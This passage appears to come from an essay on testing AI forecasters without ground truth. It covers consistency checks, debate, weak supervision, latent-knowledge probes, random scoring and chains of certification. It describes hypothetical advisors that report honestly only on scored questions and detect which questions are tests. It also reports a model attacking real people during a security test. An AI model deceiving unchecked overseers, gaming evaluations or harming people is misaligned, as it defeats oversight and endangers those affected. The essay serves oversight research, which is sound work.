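*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks. For example, the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. The paper also measured all ten in the same unit, the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and, in a separate session, gives its opposite 60%. A rival gives them 45% and 55%. The rival outscores the forecaster over the two questions whether or not the event happens. Its likelihood ratio against the forecaster is 0.45/0.5 × 0.45/0.4 if the event happens and 0.55/0.5 × 0.55/0.6 if it doesn't, both about 1.01.

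In general, let f be the forecast for the event and g the forecast for its opposite. A rival that gives the event probability p, and its opposite 1 − p, gets a ratio of p²/(f(1 − g)) if the event happens and (1 − p)²/((1 − f)g) if it doesn't. The worse of the two is as high as possible when they are equal, and its logarithm is then

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

This is the measure for an event and its opposite, and it is zero if f and g add up to 1. It is 0.010 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which Paleka and colleagues treat as roughly the smallest failure worth counting, and 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten percentage points away from 100%, but the second pair includes a forecast close to certainty, where ten points matter more. So a consistency check is a reference test that a rival can win before anyone knows the outcome.

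### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the results with Brier scores on questions with known answers. Here a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
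| Event and opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation arises because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was small, and it excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%.

The researchers then tried to improve the forecasts by replacing a model's contradictory answers with the ones the rival would bet on. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to repair them, but not reliably so on other checks. They also weren't reliably more accurate, even though more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

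In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for every contradiction in a set of forecasts at once. They asked 15 models about 14 related events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in a given range, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one set of forecasts, two neighbouring ranges had probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but the combined range had 81.67% instead of 78.33%. Betting a third of a dollar on each range and a third against the combination guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

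The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least consistent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91, but the researchers could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by guaranteed profit and only 32 by Brier score. An overseer with few known outcomes might reasonably use consistency to decide which models to test first.

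The number of contradictions depends heavily on how the overseer asks. For the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, asking about all 14 events in one session nearly eliminated them. Mentioning something irrelevant, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, increased them.

### Why a table of base rates passes every check

Suppose a predictor has records of 1,000 inspected dams. Of these, 200 had seepage, 50 had a cracked spillway, and 30 had both. For any statement about any dam, the predictor answers with the share of the 1,000 for which that statement was true.

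- It gives seepage 20% and no seepage 80%, which add up to 100%.
- It gives either problem 22% and both problems 3%. These add up to 25%, as do its 20% for seepage and 5% for a cracked spillway.
- It gives a cracked spillway 15% if there is seepage and 2.5% if there isn't. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these average 5%.

The predictor also passes the remaining checks, because shares of a single set of records always obey the rules of probability. Yet it gives the same answers for a new concrete dam and a leaking earthfill dam, and it has never been given a document about either. To pass, it only has to take all its answers from the same set of records. If it answered one question from a national record and a related one from a local record, the two answers could conflict.

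Adding more consistency checks can't expose poor forecasts that still fit some probability distribution, because such forecasts pass every check. Andrews and Sarkar rely on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who showed that a bettor can guarantee a profit if and only if the forecasts fit no probability distribution. They point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would also be coherent.

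Preferring consistent advisors may even favour those that ignore the particular case. In their experiments, adding the stock's past frequencies to the question made the forecasts more consistent, and adding a news headline about the company made them less so. A headline is information about the particular case, which an overseer would hope an advisor could use.

The same problem affects training. After training that rewarded forecasting, a language model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) became more consistent on most of Paleka and colleagues' checks, though less so on events and their opposites. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) instead proposes training on consistency itself, with an adversary that searches for contradictions. The adversary makes it harder for a model to learn only a few familiar checks, but it would find no contradictions in the table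 of base rates.

A reference test supplies the missing part if the overseer uses that table as the reference. The overseer can use the checks to screen out careless advisors immediately, then compare the rest with the table as outcomes arrive to see whether they can distinguish one dam from another. On questions without outcomes, the overseer has only the checks.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge, in the hope that the dispute narrows to something the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large piece of software that ends with the judge checking which version of a library is in use. A dispute over a dam might similarly end with the judge checking a single reading in an inspection report.

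A dishonest debater can prevent this by hiding its error among claims that nobody can check. It might say that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into blocks and claims that no block contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the claims must be false, but finding a false one would require factoring the number.

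Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. The *prover* splits its argument into claims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim until a human can judge what is left. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, provided the prover chose the right direction.

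Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Against any dishonest prover, some estimator can provably keep the prover's average winnings low without using much more computation than the prover. This holds only if each step has few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. An honest prover can win if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the claims' probabilities can't overturn the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of published studies favour a drug, most still favour it after a tenth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. The protocol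 rejects correct arguments that are unstable. Like the advisors in the faking theorems, the estimator can do well without knowing the answer, but here its success protects the overseer.

How strongly a win in debate supports an argument depends on the debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that safety cases linking success in debate to honesty need further assumptions about training and deployment. Forecasts are harder to debate because a debate has to end in something a human can judge. If the question is whether a dam will fail, a human can read a seepage measurement, but no document contains the true chance of failure, so the judge still has to turn the evidence into a probability.

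### Does a debate make its judge better?

An overseer can treat a judge who has heard a debate as the advisor and the same judge without help as the reference. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes this comparison and says that an oversight method should ideally do better than the unaided judge.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that a judge who believed everything the AI said would often pass such a test. Current models usually choose the correct answer when they are free to choose, so blind trust would beat most judges, even though it is no oversight. The unaided judge may also do worse simply because it has fewer documents than the debaters.

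One proposed score measures how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29. A judge who blindly trusts the AI gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero. In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions, debate had the best score. *Consultancy*, where the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer, did worse than the unaided judge, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to mislead.

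An overseer would want both measures because they measure different things. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 80% after a debate, and 90% when accepting the advisor's answer without question. The debate is less accurate than blind trust, but it could still be worth having, because if the advisor began to lie, blind trust would fail completely and the debate might not. A reference test can measure how accurate the judge is with the advisor as it now behaves. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' score estimates what would happen if the advisor behaved differently, but it relies on models that imitate dishonesty on request.

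Reference tests could also help an overseer choose whom to listen to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in practice people often decide whether to accept a single model's answer, which is close to consultancy. In experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with consultancy than with debate, and many of their errors came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence. If several models are available, their records on resolved questions are a better basis for choosing one than how convincing they sound.

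### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another proposal is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will learn what the labels were meant to capture instead of copying their mistakes. The weaker model is the obvious reference predictor for testing the strong one.

Agreement with the supervisor can't show whether the training worked. Suppose the supervisor correctly classifies 80% of dams as sound or defective. A model that copies the supervisor agrees with it on every dam and is right on 80% of them. A better model is right on 90%, and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. It agrees with the supervisor only when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the time. An overseer who has only the supervisor's labels would therefore see the better model as worse than the copy.

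When outcomes are available, the overseer can directly test whether the model predicts better than its supervisor. Forecasting suits this well because the overseer can train the model on the supervisor's forecasts now and score both once the outcomes are known. The overseer should first recalibrate the supervisor's forecasts, and average several attempts if they vary at random. Otherwise the model might win by smoothing out the supervisor's noise, without having any information the supervisor lacks. Even if the model wins, the test doesn't show how it behaves on questions where it disagrees with its supervisor and no outcome will show which is right.

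### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Research on *eliciting latent knowledge* tries to find out what a model takes to be true, regardless of what it says. Paleka and colleagues mention that some researchers have applied consistency checks to a model's internal activity. Those researchers look for a signal that behaves as truth should, for instance by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation.

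Like a signal for the truth, a signal for what a typical engineer would say about each dam could take opposite values for "this dam is sound" and "this dam is not sound". The overseer therefore can't tell from a signal's consistency which of the two they have found, just as they can't tell from consistent forecasts whether the forecaster knows anything about a particular dam.

A reference test could be very useful here, with the overseer treating the probability read from the internal signal as the advisor's forecast and the model's stated probability as the reference's. Suppose the model states a 10% chance of a defect for each of 50 dams, while the signal gives 80% for 25 of them and 5% for the rest. If inspectors find defects in 20 of the 80% dams and one of the 5% dams, the signal contains information that the stated forecasts left out. That is fairly direct evidence of a gap between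 what the model represents and what it reports, though the gap might come from poor training rather than dishonesty. If the signal adds nothing, the overseer may have found the wrong signal.

### From a pass to reliance

A pass is evidence about what an advisor can predict, while an overseer who relies on the advisor also needs it to report honestly where nobody will check. The argument from one to the other has four premises:

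1. The advisor beat the reference on the scored questions because it had better information. A sufficient margin and sealed forecasts make luck and copying unlikely.
2. Its information also covers the unscored questions. The overseer can check this only on questions that come close to them in subject and time span.
3. On the unscored questions, it reports what it believes. The test provides no direct evidence of this.
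4. Its reports remain accurate after people start acting on them. A test with sealed forecasts can't show this, because nobody acts on a forecast they haven't seen.

The third premise is the main gap. A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only on questions that the overseer will score. An advisor that knows the condition of 100 dams might report honestly on the 99 that inspectors will visit, but falsely call the last one safe because its earlier training rewarded telling owners what they wanted to hear. It would still get the best score its knowledge allows, and the overseer would have no reason to doubt its report on the last dam, the only one that no inspection will check.

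### Scoring a random sample

The overseer can narrow this gap by choosing at random which questions to score. If the advisor can't tell which ones the overseer will choose, and every question has some chance of being chosen, an honest report has the best expected score on all of them.

The advisor's incentive to report honestly weakens as the chance that a question will be scored falls. Suppose the advisor believes that an event has a 50% chance but reports 10%. If the overseer scores the question, the false report worsens the advisor's expected Brier score by 0.4² = 0.16. If each 0.01 is worth $1, that is an expected loss of $16. If the overseer scores only one question in 20, the expected loss falls to 80 cents, and the advisor gains by misreporting whenever doing so gets it something worth more than that. The overseer can restore the full $16 by making each scored question count 20 times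 as much, but the advisor's total score will then depend more on luck.

A random sample also gives the overseer an unbiased estimate of the advisor's average lead over the reference across all questions. It is much less useful for finding rare false reports. If 1% of a large number of reports are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3%. Even a false report in the sample may go unnoticed, because a single outcome rarely proves that a forecast was dishonest.

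The method also depends on what "without ground truth" means. When the overseer can pay to learn any outcome, such as by sending inspectors to a dam, selecting questions at random gives each one a chance of being checked on a limited budget. But a forecast about the next century, or about a policy that nobody will adopt, has no chance of being selected, and the advisor can tell this from the question.

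### Models that suspect a test

Random selection works only if the advisor treats all questions alike, and models increasingly notice signs of testing. In December 2026, UK AISI, a government institute that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. The technical report behind this assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

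If a model behaves the same way whether or not it notices a test, noticing is harmless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's own audit found that in 43% of transcripts, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, an overseer can't tell how much to discount a good result.

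A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be mistaken. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier model tried to attack real people during a security test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. An advisor may similarly be wrong about whether the overseer will score a question, and its incentive to be honest depends on that belief.

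Even an imperfect ability to recognise scored questions would make the overseer's checks less effective. Suppose the overseer will score 100 questions out of 1,000, and the advisor guesses which ones with 80% accuracy. It flags 80 of the scored questions and 180 of the others as likely to be scored. A flagged question then has a 31% chance of being scored and an unflagged one has a 2.7% chance, so the incentive to be honest is about 11 times weaker on unflagged questions. These make up 80% of the unscored questions but only 20% of the scored ones, so the overseer's sample would mostly show how the advisor behaves when it expects to be scored.

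In forecasting, unlike in many other tests, the overseer can simply collect all the forecasts first and then choose at random which to score. The advisor can't detect which questions will be scored while it is answering, because nobody has chosen them yet. The questions must still be ones the overseer wants answered, since the advisor might recognize invented ones. An advisor that suspects every question is a test expects all its answers to be checked, so it is less of a problem here than one that can tell which questions are tests. But random selection can't hide the fact that some questions will never have an outcome.

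### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to address the third premise by training the advisor so that it has no reason to be dishonest, rather than by giving it an incentive to be honest.

Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that estimates how likely statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data would record most text as claims that someone made, and would state as plain fact only things such as direct measurements and proven results. The predictor could then treat "the dam's owner says it is safe" as evidence about the owner and the dam, without learning to talk like the owner. They call such a predictor *disinterested* because training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world. It could predict that a warning would lead people to drain a reservoir,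 but it wouldn't choose its forecast to bring that about.

Their safety argument is roughly that a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm by design. Only a tiny share of possible predictors do this, and training that ignores consequences does not steer the search toward them. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small, under assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are. A separate safeguard would withhold answers that the predictor itself rates as too likely to cause harm.

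If the assumptions hold, the argument covers unscored questions as well as scored ones, which no reference test can do. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-labelling system must achieve without providing one, and they don't claim that the predictor would be right. Their safety guarantee excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. An overseer would therefore still need a reference test to find out whether the predictor knew enough to be useful, since a disinterested predictor could honestly report 1 in 2,100 for every dam.

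The two approaches can conflict. Bengio and colleagues require that results from deployment don't influence which predictors people choose next. An overseer who regularly replaced advisors according to how their published forecasts turned out would break this condition, because an advisor could do well by making its own predictions come true. For example, a published forecast of a bank run might cause one. Sealing the forecasts until the outcome is known prevents this, since a forecast nobody has read can't influence events.

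### When each advisor becomes the next reference

As AI systems improve, an overseer might use each certified advisor as the reference for the next. If every comparison uses the same questions, average leads in logarithmic score add up. For example, if the first advisor leads the original reference by 0.05 per question and the second leads the first by 0.03, the second leads the original reference by 0.08.

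The sum means little if the questions change between tests. One advisor might beat a panel of engineers on seepage, and a newer one might beat that advisor on earthquakes. These results don't show that the newer advisor would beat the engineers on seepage.

The risk of a mistaken certificate also grows with each test in a chain. If each test has a 5% chance of certifying an advisor that is no better than its reference, and the tests are independent, a chain of ten has up to a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. To keep that chance below 5%, each test would need an error limit of about 0.5%. Later tests may also need more questions, because the advisor's lead tends to shrink as references improve, and a lead one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many questions to detect.

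Suppose the original reference has a long-run Brier score of 0.20. The first advisor's is 0.22, which is worse, but it passes by luck and becomes the next reference. A second advisor with a score of 0.21 then gets a valid certificate for beating the first, even though it is worse than the original reference. The first mistake leaves the standard weaker than it was at the start until a later advisor scores below 0.20. The overseer can detect the mistake by keeping the original reference in every round, which is easy if the reference is a formula or a stored copy of a model and harder if it is a panel of people.

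A chain can also preserve errors that all its members share. If every advisor underestimates the risk from a kind of foundation that has never failed during a test, their forecasts for it will be nearly the same, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The overseer might also ask a certified advisor to help judge its successor on unscored questions. That judgement is only as reliable as the older advisor's honesty on those questions, which its certification test didn't measure.

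A wrong certificate does much more harm when outcomes are missing and the overseer scores later advisors against the certified advisor's forecasts instead. Suppose the certified advisor puts a dam's chance of failure at 1 in 50,000 a year, and the true figure is 1 in 500. A new advisor that forecasts 1 in 500 will score worse than one that repeats 1 in 50,000. Later advisors therefore have to copy the error to pass, whereas they could pass by correcting it if the overseer had outcomes.
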